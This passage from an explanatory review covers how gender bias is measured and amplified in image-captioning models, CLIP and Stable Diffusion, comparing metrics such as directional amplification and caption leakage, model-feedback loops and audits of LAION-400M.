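The model gets the 60 visible cases right. For each unclear image it gives "woman" a probability of 0.7, which is correct, since annotators wrote "woman" for 70% of such images. But if it always outputs the most likely word, it writes "woman" for all 40. The total share of "woman" captions is then 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82, or 82%, compared with 70% in the annotators' captions. In general, if *p* is the share of the more common gender and *v* is the share of images in which gender is visible, the model increases the more common gender's share by (1 − *v*)(1 − *p*), here 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

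A model could instead choose at random according to its probabilities, writing "woman" for about 28 of the 40 unclear images, which would keep the total at 70. But it would contradict the annotators in about 17 of the 40 cases, compared with 12 for the model that always picks "woman". A developer who judges models by accuracy will prefer the one that amplifies, even though all 12 of that model's mistakes are about people the annotators called men.

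Taori and Hashimoto (2022) make a similar argument about occupation in *Data Feedback Loops*. They imagine pictures of female health workers who could each be a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. If nothing visible distinguishes doctors from nurses, a model that picks the most likely label labels them all nurses.

Captioning systems often use beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at each step, then outputs the most probable complete one. This is close to always picking the most likely word. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) found that beam search favoured the pronoun gender that was more common in the training data, as the kitchen example predicts. But *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found beam search the least biased method by some measures of generated text, and about equal to random sampling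 by others. Neither result is about captions, so the size of the effect in captioning remains uncertain.

### When is amplification strongest?

The kitchen example treats gender as either visible or not, and it implies that amplification shrinks as the data become more one-sided. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) reports a different pattern from a controlled experiment. The researchers sorted small pictures of clothes, animals and objects into two arbitrary classes and inverted some of them, as in a photographic negative. By inverting more pictures from one class than from the other, they could set exactly how well inversion predicted the class. Inversion corresponds to the kitchen and class to gender.

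There was no amplification when the data had no bias. Amplification then generally grew with the bias, until the bias was nearly complete and there was little left to amplify. This probably differs from the kitchen example because real pictures often contain faint evidence of a person's gender. A slight sign that someone is a man can tip the model towards "man" if 55% of the people in kitchens are women, but not if 90% are.

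Amplification occurred mainly when the models could recognize whether an image was inverted more easily than they could recognize its class. Captioned photographs of distant or half-hidden people present a similar problem, because a setting such as a kitchen is easier to recognize than the person's gender. Very small models and the largest models both amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones. The very small models probably did so because they could learn only the easy cue. In one test, the setting that gave the best accuracy did not minimize amplification, so developers may have to choose between the two.

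### Counting how often gender and objects occur together

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure on which most later ones build. Like Tang and colleagues after them, they start with b(o, g), the share of the gender-labelled images of an object or activity *o* that show someone of gender *g*. They calculate this once from the training labels (b*) and once from the model's predictions on new images (b̃). For each *o*, they take the gender with a share above one half in training, and average the change:

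mean amplification = (1 / |O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)]

where |O| is the number of objects or activities. The kitchen example would score 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12.

*Men Also Like Shopping* tested two recognition models, neither of which wrote captions. One predicted the activity in a photograph and who was doing it, using the imSitu dataset. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions. Across 212 activities the mean amplification was 0.050, although only 46% of the activities showed any. The other model predicted the gender of people in COCO images and which of 66 kinds of object were present. Its mean amplification was 0.036, and 66% of the objects showed some. In both datasets, amplification was greater for the activities and objects that were already the most skewed toward one gender.

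### Which way does the influence run?

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the COCO predictions and found serious faults in this score. The score classes ovens as male because men appear in 56% of the oven images, but men make up 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens lean towards women. The model strengthened that lean, and the score recorded this as a reduction in bias.

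The score is also very sensitive to the cut-off at which the model turns a probability into a prediction. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the test images, when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two shares matched, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of the average came from the model predicting "man" too often overall, which counts as amplification for every object that the score treats as male. Individual objects could still have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out in the mean.

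Their replacement separates the influence of objects on predicted gender from the influence of gender on predicted objects:

BiasAmp = (1 / (|A| |T|)) Σ s(a, t) Δ(a, t)

Here *a* is a gender, *t* is an object, and |A| and |T| are the numbers of each. The sign s(a, t) is +1 if the two occur together in the data more often than chance would predict, and −1 otherwise. The change Δ takes one of two forms:

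- object to gender: P(model predicts a | t present) − P(a | t present)
- gender to object: P(model predicts t | a present) − P(t | a present)

For example, by the 2017 score, the male share for keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. The amplification came from images that contained a keyboard, where the model predicted "man" 78% of the time instead of 70%. The score alone could also suggest that the model added keyboards to images of men, but it predicted keyboards for men less often than they occurred.

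Wang and Russakovsky also trained models on images with the people covered. Object-to-gender amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as expected, since the models had to guess gender from the surroundings. Gender-to-object amplification fell from about zero to −0.005. They warn that such scores vary considerably between training runs of the same model. They also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no margin of error.

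All amplification scores measure a model against its training data. A captioning model that wrote "her boss" as often as the annotators did, and for the same kinds of pictures, would score zero, even though the pictures didn't show who was the boss. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this limit and advise against using amplification alone when the truth is unknown or when a model should not reproduce the labels.

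### How much does the rest of the caption give away?

Counting objects also misses differences in wording. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, selected COCO captions that mentioned beds, frisbees and umbrellas equally often for men and women, but with different verbs. For example, men were more often "laying" on a bed and women were more often "sitting" on one. Two scores based on counts showed no bias, even when 90% of the captions for each gender used that gender's typical verb.

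Leakage scores use the whole sentence. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed LIC, which stands for "leakage for image captioning". They replace every gender word with a blank, so that "a woman in a white dress holding an umbrella" becomes "a ___ in a white dress holding an umbrella". A classifier then tries to recover the person's labelled gender from what is left. For a set of *N* captions, the score is

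(1 / N) Σ s(y) × 1[classifier is right about y]

where *s* is the classifier's confidence in its answer for caption *y*, and the last factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Hirota and colleagues calculate this for the model's captions (LIC_M) and for human captions of the same images (LIC_D), with a separately trained classifier for each. The final measure is LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D, and a positive value means that the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human ones. Because people use a wider vocabulary, the researchers first blank out any word in the human captions that the model never uses.

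They tested nine captioning models on COCO images, with equal numbers of men and women. On a scale of 0 to 100, captions that revealed nothing about gender would score 25, since the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of one half. The human captions scored 38 to 40 and the models' captions 43 to 51. LIC, the model's score minus the human score, was positive for all nine models, ranging from 3.7 to 11.8. For OSCAR, the most accurate of the nine, the human captions scored 39.3 and the model's 48.5, so more than half of the model's excess over 25 was already present in the human captions.

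Not all of this is stereotyping. If more of the men than the women in COCO are playing baseball, accurate captions will also reveal gender. Subtracting the score for human-written captions removes much of this problem, but captions from a model that describes people in fewer, more standard phrases may still be easier to classify.

Hirota and colleagues also covered parts of the images to find the source of the leakage. OSCAR's score fell from 48.5 to 46.2 when they covered the object most strongly linked to gender, to 39.7 when they covered the person, and to 39.0 when they covered both. Because 39.0 is still far above 25, they conclude that the language component produces much of the bias by itself. But the rest of the background remained visible, so the model may still have picked up gender clues from the setting, such as a kitchen. Meister and colleagues later showed that COCO backgrounds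 reveal a lot about gender.

### Where the measures disagree

Hirota and colleagues scored the same nine models in several ways. The table shows five of them. The gender error rate is the only score that doesn't measure amplification, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | LIC | Gender error | 2017 score (×100) | Object to gender (×100) | Gender to object (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
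| NIC | 3.7 | 14.3% | 4.25 | 3.05 | 0.09 |
| FC | 8.6 | 10.1% | 4.01 | 3.85 | 0.28 |
| Att2in | 7.6 | 4.1% | 0.32 | 3.60 | 0.29 |
| OSCAR | 9.2 | 1.4% | 1.52 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| NIC+ (NIC with extra training) | 7.2 | 12.9% | 6.07 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Of the nine models, NIC has the lowest LIC but the highest rate of gender errors, while OSCAR has the lowest rate of gender errors but the second-highest LIC. The Equalizer, which Burns and colleagues had modified to reduce gender errors, has the highest LIC, at 11.8.

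The way LIC works may explain part of this. The classifier has to recover the person's labelled gender, so a model that mistakes a woman for a man and describes her in typically male terms misleads the classifier and lowers its LIC. A model that recognizes gender well gives the classifier better clues. Nair and colleagues got results that fit this explanation when they covered more and more of the people in COCO images and had the captioning model BLIP describe what was left. When a box hid each person completely, BLIP's LIC fell from 11.3 to 0.1, although it was relying more on the surroundings to guess gender.

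LIC also depends on the classifier. Hirota and colleagues call LIC robust because NIC scored lowest and the Equalizer highest with all three language encoders they tried. But the finding that every model amplifies bias does not hold with one of those encoders, a version of the language model BERT adapted to the task, which gave NIC a score of −0.8 and another model a score of 0.3.

Nair and colleagues propose a measure called DBAC, which combines a leakage classifier with the separation of directions. For each direction they calculate a bias value ω for the human captions and for the model's, and then

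DBAC = (ω_model − ω_human) / (ω_model + ω_human)

They applied it to 13 captioning models, ten of them trained on COCO. Eight of those ten strengthened the influence of objects on gender words. NIC had the highest score, 27 on a scale from −100 to 100. The three models not trained on COCO, including the chatbot-style LLaVA, all scored slightly below zero. In the BLIP test, the score rose from 10 to 33 as the people disappeared from the images.

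In the opposite direction, from gender to objects, all 13 models scored below zero, usually around −40. Nair and colleagues conclude that the models describe what men and women are doing more fairly than people do, but this is doubtful because a model can also score below zero by mentioning objects less often than people do. In this direction, ω is the classifier's accuracy multiplied by how often the captions mention the object and divided by how common the gender is. A model that mentioned an object half as often as people do would score 100 × (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1), about −33, even if the classifier could recover gender equally well from both sets of captions.

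The evidence on gender words is fairly consistent. Models trained on COCO tend to guess gender from the surroundings, and they write "man" and "woman" to match those surroundings more often than the data justify. Results differ by measure on whether they also exaggerate what men and women do, wear and carry. None of these tests specifically covered rank.

### Captions enriched by language models

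These studies used short human captions for training or comparison, but developers now train many models on long machine-generated ones. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota et al., 2024) compares COCO's captions with three enriched sets of captions for the same images. GPT-4 Vision wrote the ShareGPT4V captions from the images. For FuseCap, several vision models extracted details such as objects, and ChatGPT merged these with the original caption. For CapsFusion, BLIP wrote a new caption and ChatGPT merged it with the original.

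The researchers then trained a copy of BLIP on each of the four sets and had it caption new COCO images. They measured gender error, LIC and "recall disparity", which is the average difference between men and women in how often captions mention an object that is present. To measure hallucination, they counted mentions of objects that were not in the picture. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the training captions, and the number after it is for the trained model's captions.

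| Training captions | Gender error (%) | LIC | Recall disparity | Mentioned objects that are absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 3.1 |
| CapsFusion | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 2.2 → 4.4 |
| FuseCap | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 4.0 → 6.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 5.7 → 6.9 |

All three enriched sets were more biased than the COCO captions on every measure, and so were the models trained on them. Hirota and colleagues report that these models amplified gender bias by 30.9% on average and hallucination by 59.5%. They give no formula for either figure in the main text. The 59.5% matches the average relative increase in the last column for the three enriched sets, and the 30.9% is close to the 31% by which their combined recall disparity grew.

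The amplification figure calls for cautious interpretation because the measures again disagree. By LIC, the model trained on ordinary COCO captions added the most bias (5.5 points), while the model trained on ShareGPT4V produced captions that were less biased than its training captions. Gender error also rose most for COCO. Only recall disparity grew more for all three enriched sets than for COCO. The study is therefore better evidence that models inherit bias from enriched captions than that enrichment increases amplification.

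Length accounts for some of the inherited bias. A ShareGPT4V caption is about 15 times as long as a COCO caption, so it gives a classifier far more clues to gender, including accurate ones. Across the four sets, LIC correlated almost perfectly with the share of visible objects that the captions mentioned. Recall disparity also counts differences whether or not they fit a stereotype. For instance, the ShareGPT4V captions were more likely to mention a handbag when the person was a man.

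### Do model-written captions make later models worse?

Models are increasingly trained on captions written by other models. Sometimes several models write or rewrite the captions in turn, and each can add its own associations. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a system whose developers used an internal model, trained on Facebook and Instagram videos, to write captions. About 3% of the video captions were repetitive, so the developers had a small Llama language model rewrite them, with prompts such as one asking for a "vivid" description in under thirty words.

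In the kitchen example, retraining on the model's own captions would not raise the 82%, because the model already writes "woman" for every unclear image. But the next model would assign "woman" a higher probability for those images, since all their training captions would now use that word. With real photographs, that higher probability could outweigh faint signs that someone is a man, and the percentage would keep rising.

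Taori and Hashimoto observed gender bias in image labels rise as models were trained on labels from earlier models. They started with 20,000 imSitu images and added 5,000 in each round, with either half or four fifths of the new labels coming from the latest model. For activities in which 60 to 80% of the people in the original data were women, the average share of women was 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds it reached 95% when the model labelled half of the new images and 97% when it labelled four fifths. The share of men rose in the same way for activities that leaned towards men.

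They also proved that bias in such a loop does not have to grow without limit. Suppose that each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, and that a newly trained model's bias always stays within δ of the bias in its training data. Total amplification then stays below δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. If δ is 0.01 and people supply half of the new labels, the limit is two percentage points. The imSitu model started with a gap of 20 points, so its limit was at least 40 points. This offers no protection when the share starts at 70%, because the share can rise by only 30 points.

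In a text-based study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had written. They tested how much better it recognized people's professions for one gender than for the other. When each new biography began with the opening words of a real one, their measure of this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. By the fifth round the gap was 19.4. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and later fell to 13.5, by which time the model did no better than chance on the knowledge test. The bias can therefore grow before developers notice any loss of quality, but it doesn't grow steadily.

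Generated images had a less consistent effect. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of COCO's training photographs with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, then trained two captioning models. Neither LIC nor gender errors showed a clear trend. For one model, LIC was 3.6 with real photographs, 7.6 with 20% of them replaced and 2.2 with all of them replaced. The researchers suggest that the generator's blurred faces may have hidden people's gender, and that its biases may have resembled those already in COCO. They also kept the human-written captions, so the models learned from the same text whichever images were used.

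## How much of the bias in CLIP and image generators comes from web captions?

CLIP and the early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, learned from alt-text. To find out how much of their gender bias comes from that text, researchers need to know which words accompany pictures of women and which accompany pictures of men. LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-text pairs, has no gender labels, so early audits could examine only parts of it.

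### Who appears in LAION-400M?

In October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues published labels for the people in the 91% of the dataset that they could download. Detection software drew 276.8 million boxes around people, and the researchers kept 199.9 million after discarding the smallest. A person who checked 200 images found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

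Three vision-language models then classified the perceived gender of the people in a sample of 3 million boxes. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and used it to label the rest. The classifier's labels matched human labels for 95% of the people in one test collection and 90% in another, where the researchers suspect that about a tenth of the human labels are wrong.

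About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so women make up about 45% of the people with an assigned gender. That is a larger share than in COCO, where estimates range from 25% to 33%. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. Alt-text usually describes a whole image, so if everyone in a picture is a man, a contrastive model links every word of the caption to men.

### Which words accompany men and women?

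Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt-text for 63 crime words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Men appear in slightly more than half of the images that show only one gender, so they would make up roughly 80 to 85% of such images with a crime word. People whom the software labelled Black appeared with crime words 51% more often than predicted, and those it labelled Middle Eastern appeared with them 206% more often.

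These captions aren't necessarily wrong or unfair. The word list includes "warrant" and "prosecution", so a picture of a police officer or a lawyer can count the same as a picture of a thief. But a contrastive model isn't given the distinction between them either.

The captions of men are also more negative. The researchers rated the tone of the captions with VADER, which uses fixed rules and a word list. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those of men were negative, compared with 21% of those of women. A trained classifier also rated the captions of men as more negative.

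So women do not fare worse on every measure. But positive captions can still be stereotyped, since one that calls a woman "beautiful" counts as positive. Captions of women also scored higher for hate speech, and many of the highest scores came from pornographic text. Part of that difference may arise because the scoring program was designed to detect hatred of women and immigrants.

To look for broader themes, the researchers had a vision-language model write a new caption for each person, then measured which topics were associated with each group. Topics associated with white women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, while those associated with white men included ice hockey, motor racing and management. "Management" is one of the few hints about authority in the audit, but it comes from the model's captions, so it may reflect the model's assumptions as well as the photographs.

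Crime words were rare in the new captions, at 0.1 to 0.3%, perhaps because the researchers had asked for objective descriptions. They were still nearly three times as common for men as for women. Replacing alt-text with generated captions may therefore remove most of the crime words but leave them more common for men than for women.

### Earlier audits

In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed ordinary words into its public search page and got pornographic pictures for many words connected with women, including "aunty" and "mummy". The search page ranked images with CLIP, so the results could reflect CLIP as well as the data.

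Birhane and colleagues counted how many captions had a sexual or violent term, such as "porn" or "rape", in the caption or web address. The share was 28% of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 34% of those containing "desi", a word for people from South Asia, and 16% of those containing "nun". These figures may be too high because the list of terms included "adult" and "hot", and a simple text search for "hot" would also find "photo". They also searched for "CEO", but presented the results as examples and did not count how many showed men.

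For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had crowdworkers label 35,347 people in Google's Conceptual Captions, with three workers for each person. To reduce the influence of the surroundings, the workers saw only the part of the picture containing the person when judging gender. They labelled 63.6% of the people as men and 35.1% as women.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions, a web collection, is less balanced than COCO, because its gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, compared with 23.7 in COCO. But workers were "unsure" about the gender of more than a quarter of the people in COCO, which shrinks the gap there. Among people with an assigned gender, Conceptual Captions is slightly more balanced, with 36% women compared with 33% in COCO.

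The two genders also appear in different situations. The workers described 43% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5% of the women and 27% of the men as doing sports. They judged 51% of the women and 28% of the men to look happy. If LAION-400M is similar, some of the difference in the tone of its captions may come from the photographs.

Garcia and colleagues also measured leakage in two captioning models trained on Conceptual Captions. With gender words removed, a classifier with a chance accuracy of 50% guessed the person's gender correctly from 75% and 77% of the models' captions and from about 73% and 74% of the original web captions. So about nine tenths of the models' above-chance leakage was already present in the web captions.

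### Testing whether the data predict the models

Gender labels for all of LAION-400M let Girrbach and colleagues compare bias in the data with bias in models, word by word. They took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from earlier research on image search, and a second list of 356 words from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). Every word appears at least 100 times in the alt-text.

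For each word *c*, they measured bias in the data as the female share of the images with that word in the caption:

f(c) = women-only images / (women-only images + men-only images)

To measure bias in CLIP, they used a set of pictures of women, F, and a set of pictures of men, M. They calculated how similar the word's embedding is to the embedding of each picture, and then

d(c) = (mean similarity to F − mean similarity to M) / standard deviation of all the similarities

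For example, if "manager" has an average similarity of 0.21 to the pictures of women and 0.22 to those of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then d is −0.5. A negative score means the word is closer to the pictures of men. Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable even if their similarities vary by different amounts.

The Stable Diffusion test used the prompt "A picture of a manager", replacing "manager" with a different word each time. Generation for each word stopped once 100 images each showed one person of recognizable gender, or after 500 images in total. The bias measure was the share of these people who were women.

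Finally, they drew the straight line that best predicted the model's bias from f(c). The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 when every word lies exactly on the line, and 0 when the line predicts no better than assigning every word the average bias.

For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the pictures of men and women also came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two other collections. The researchers found similar results for 12 CLIP models. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These figures are for the list of roles and occupations. The fit was weaker for the second list, which contains more adjectives and other general words that often appear in captions of things other than people.

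### What does "60 to 70% of the bias" mean?

Girrbach and colleagues summarize these results by saying the data predict 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage refers to differences between words. If a model associates "nurse" with women more strongly than it does "sailor", the captions account for much of that difference. The figure doesn't mean that 60 to 70% of stereotyped pictures come from captions, or that better captions would remove that much of the bias.

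R² also doesn't measure bias that applies equally to every word. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the training images for three occupations, and a generator shows women in 10%, 25% and 40% of its pictures. The points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, even though the generator has halved the share of women in every occupation and shows mostly men in the one where women were the majority.

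The real models show some bias of this kind. Words that appear equally often with men and women tend to lean male in CLIP, and many words that appear mostly with women still produce mostly images of men in Stable Diffusion.

Predictions for a single word, such as a job title, can also be far off, even though the line describes the whole vocabulary fairly well. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 times the typical spread between words.

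The link between gender bias in the data and in CLIP may also fail within particular groups of words. Girrbach and colleagues found positive but low correlations when they analyzed 59 crime words and 42 personality traits separately. Both groups are small, and nearly all the crime words were associated more with men in both the data and CLIP, which left little variation to predict. They reported no separate result for words about rank, such as "boss" or "assistant".

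### Why the correlation doesn't prove cause

A CLIP model starts with random numbers and learns only from its training pairs, so its associations must come from those pairs. But the correlation doesn't show that a word's associations come from the captions containing that word. For example, CLIP might associate "manager" with men partly because the word appears in similar captions to "executive" and "director". Changing only the captions with "manager" might then have less effect than the line predicts.

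Another source of bias in Stable Diffusion is the component that interprets prompts, which comes from OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on private data. LAION also used CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs from the web matched well enough to keep. An association in CLIP could therefore have influenced both the dataset and the generator, making them similar even if neither affected the other.

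The gender labels could also add to the correlation. The classifier that produced them sometimes relied on clothing, and it began as SigLIP, another contrastive model. If the classifier and CLIP both tend to associate suits with men, some of their agreement comes from that association.

A stronger test would be to train two models on two datasets that differ only in how often certain words appear with women. Experiments with rebalanced training data come closer to this.

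Even that test would not isolate the effect of caption writers' guesses. The female share for "nurse" depends on who works as a nurse, which nurses people photograph, which photographs they put on the web and how they caption them. Even if every caption were accurate, "nurse" would still appear mostly with women. Girrbach and colleagues measured the combined influence of the images and the text. No one has determined how many of the captions containing "manager" describe an actual manager.

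### What could account for the rest?

Several things could explain the 30 to 40% of the variation that the line misses:

- **Related words:** A word can pick up an association from other words that often appear near it. Girrbach and colleagues consider this the most promising explanation to study next.
- **A curved relationship:** Stable Diffusion seems to push shares towards the extremes, so that a moderate majority in the data becomes a large one in the pictures. But fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.
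- **Measurement error:** Some words appear in only about 100 captions, and not all of those images show a person. If 25 of them show only men or only women, chance alone can easily shift the female share by 10 points. Words with several meanings add more noise.
- **Training:** The order in which a model receives examples, and the method that adjusts its numbers, may affect how strongly it learns an association.
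- **Different data:** Girrbach and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with LAION-400M, although its developers trained it on parts of the larger LAION-5B.

A mismatch between captions and prompts could also contribute. The female share for "mechanic" includes captions such as "young female mechanic", but the prompt contains only "mechanic".

### The amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied an apparent mismatch between Stable Diffusion's images and its training data. A model that learns to reproduce its training data should show about the same share of female engineers as the data. But women made up 25% of the people in training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, and 10% of the people in the generated images.

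They compared training images and generated images for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 500 captions that mentioned it and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". CLIP classified the people by gender. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

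For engineers this is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57.

The training captions were very different from the prompts. On average, 59.5% of them explicitly indicated gender, and writers mentioned it more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job, as they did for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. This is the same marking that appears in crowd-written captions.

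Captions mention gender more often for female mechanics than for male ones, which changes what a model learns from the word "mechanic" on its own. Gender is missing from the captions of 32% of the female mechanics and 70% of the male ones. If women made up 20% of all the mechanics pictured, they would make up only about 10% of those whose captions don't mention gender. In the data for engineers, women were 40% of those whose captions indicated gender and 10% of the rest, which matches their 10% share in the generated images.

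Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. They removed captions with gender information, picked the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, or did both. In a final test, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
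| Captions without gender information | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender information | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions state the gender, and Stable Diffusion followed the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state it, amplification was 2.05 points, still much less than 12.57.

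Picking similar captions also corrected for differences in what a word meant. In the random sample, "president" often referred to the head of a company or an association. The generator usually drew a national leader, often an American one, and most of the images with the closest captions also showed national leaders. A study of authority has to allow for this, because titles such as "president" and "director" cover jobs with very different numbers of women.

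The results depended heavily on the prompt. After both corrections, amplification was 8.72 points for prompts starting with "A portrait photo of" but only 1.11 points, not significantly different from zero, for those starting with "A photo of the face of". Small changes in wording could also reverse the direction of the bias. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

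Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones. For example, they would exclude an occupation if women were 60% of the people in its training images but 20% in its generated images. The average could therefore miss some of the general lean towards men that Girrbach and colleagues later observed.

Much of the apparent amplification in the study comes from the way people write captions, which the generator reproduces fairly accurately. If writers had mentioned gender equally often for male and female mechanics, the captions without gender information would have contained the same share of women as the full set. The pictures are still stereotyped, though, and someone who types "engineer" gets 10% women.

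### Do larger datasets help?

There is little reason to expect less bias from a larger dataset if the new image-caption pairs come from the same sources. The dataset will contain more pictures of female engineers, but also more of male engineers, in about the same proportions as before.

The largest test supports this. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs collected by Google. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, and every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models differed only in how often training repeated the same pairs.

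The models matched 83 to 88% of random images to the word "male" rather than "female", with no consistent change as the training data grew. The images came from ImageNet, which consists largely of animals and objects, so this test shows a general tendency towards "male" more than a stereotype. A second test used photographs of faces and pairs of occupations, including "secretary" and "manager", and "receptionist" and "executive". The link between gender and occupation was no weaker in models trained on 100 billion image-caption pairs than in those trained on 10 billion.

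Other researchers report that more data makes bias worse. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on two billion LAION pairs. They measured how unevenly the models assigned crime words and negative traits to men and women. The traits concerned either warmth towards others or agency (qualities such as assertiveness). They report that the larger dataset increased gender bias throughout.

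Their detailed results are more mixed. Across two model sizes, two collections of photographs and three kinds of words, the gender gap grew in seven of the 12 comparisons and shrank in five. For the larger model on one collection, the score for crime words fell from 3.10 to 1.24. The score is a relative difference, so it can change a lot when a model rarely assigns a label to either gender.

They also compared LAION-400M with OpenAI's private dataset of the same size. The paper's abstract describes the LAION models as fairer on gender, but its results section describes them as more biased. The scores mostly support the results section, since the LAION models had the larger gender gap in eight of 12 comparisons. For the larger models, scores on crime words differed widely: 2.18 and 3.10 for LAION, and 0.23 and 0.20 for OpenAI. The source of the data may therefore matter more than the amount,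 but nobody outside OpenAI can check what makes its dataset different.

Enlarging a dataset can also change its mix of text. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compared samples of alt-text from LAION-400M and its successor, a set of two billion English pairs, and found hateful text more common in the larger set. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) used portraits of people of different races to test models trained on these two datasets. Girrbach and colleagues summarize a later study of 14 such models, in which the larger dataset made some large models more likely to label Black and Latino men "criminal", by 65% and 69%, but made some smaller models less likely to do so.

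## How do current models assign gender to people in images?

Most people now encounter vision-language models as chatbots that describe photographs or answer questions about them. These models rarely mistake a clearly visible woman for a man. When a person's gender is hard to see, as with a firefighter in full gear or someone photographed from behind, the models' answers depend heavily on how the user words the request.

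### Clearly visible people

*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the numerical features that models such as CLIP and LLaVA compute from photographs of faces. For most models, the classifiers matched the gender label about 99.9% of the time.

Captions of clear photographs are also reliable. Xiang and colleagues tested six open models on COCO and found that error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and by less than 0.2 points in four of the models. By contrast, the standard captioning model that Burns and colleagues tested in 2018 misgendered women far more often than men.

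Part of this improvement comes from the choice of pictures. Xiang and colleagues used only photographs of one person, and only if human labellers could determine the person's gender and the human-written captions agreed with the label.

*Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala, 2025) tested three commercial chatbots on 50 fashion photographs, half of men and half of women. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Grok, in Spanish, to describe "the person" in each picture. Copilot consistently answered that request in gender-neutral terms, so they asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead. Each chatbot wrote two captions per picture, and the researchers combined them, giving priority to any caption that mentioned gender.

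| Chatbot | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Copilot | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Grok | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The study concludes that GPT-4o and Grok reinforce stereotypes more than Copilot does. However, it counted a caption as stereotypical if the caption gave the gender that the person's clothes, hair or accessories suggested, so calling a woman in a dress "a woman" counted as a stereotype. In 43 of the 50 pictures, the suggested gender was also the person's labelled gender.

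Only four pictures showed someone whose appearance suggested the other gender. GPT-4o and Copilot each got one wrong, Grok got one right, and all three stayed neutral on the rest. The chatbots may become more cautious when the cues conflict, but four pictures are too few to tell. The clearest result is that mentioning "man or woman" in the request made Copilot assign a gender in half the pictures.

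### Examples in the prompt

Users can also influence a model by putting a few example images and captions in the prompt, a technique called in-context learning. Xiang and colleagues gave the models up to eight examples whose captions all mentioned gender. When the examples showed men, the models generally made more errors on women, and vice versa.

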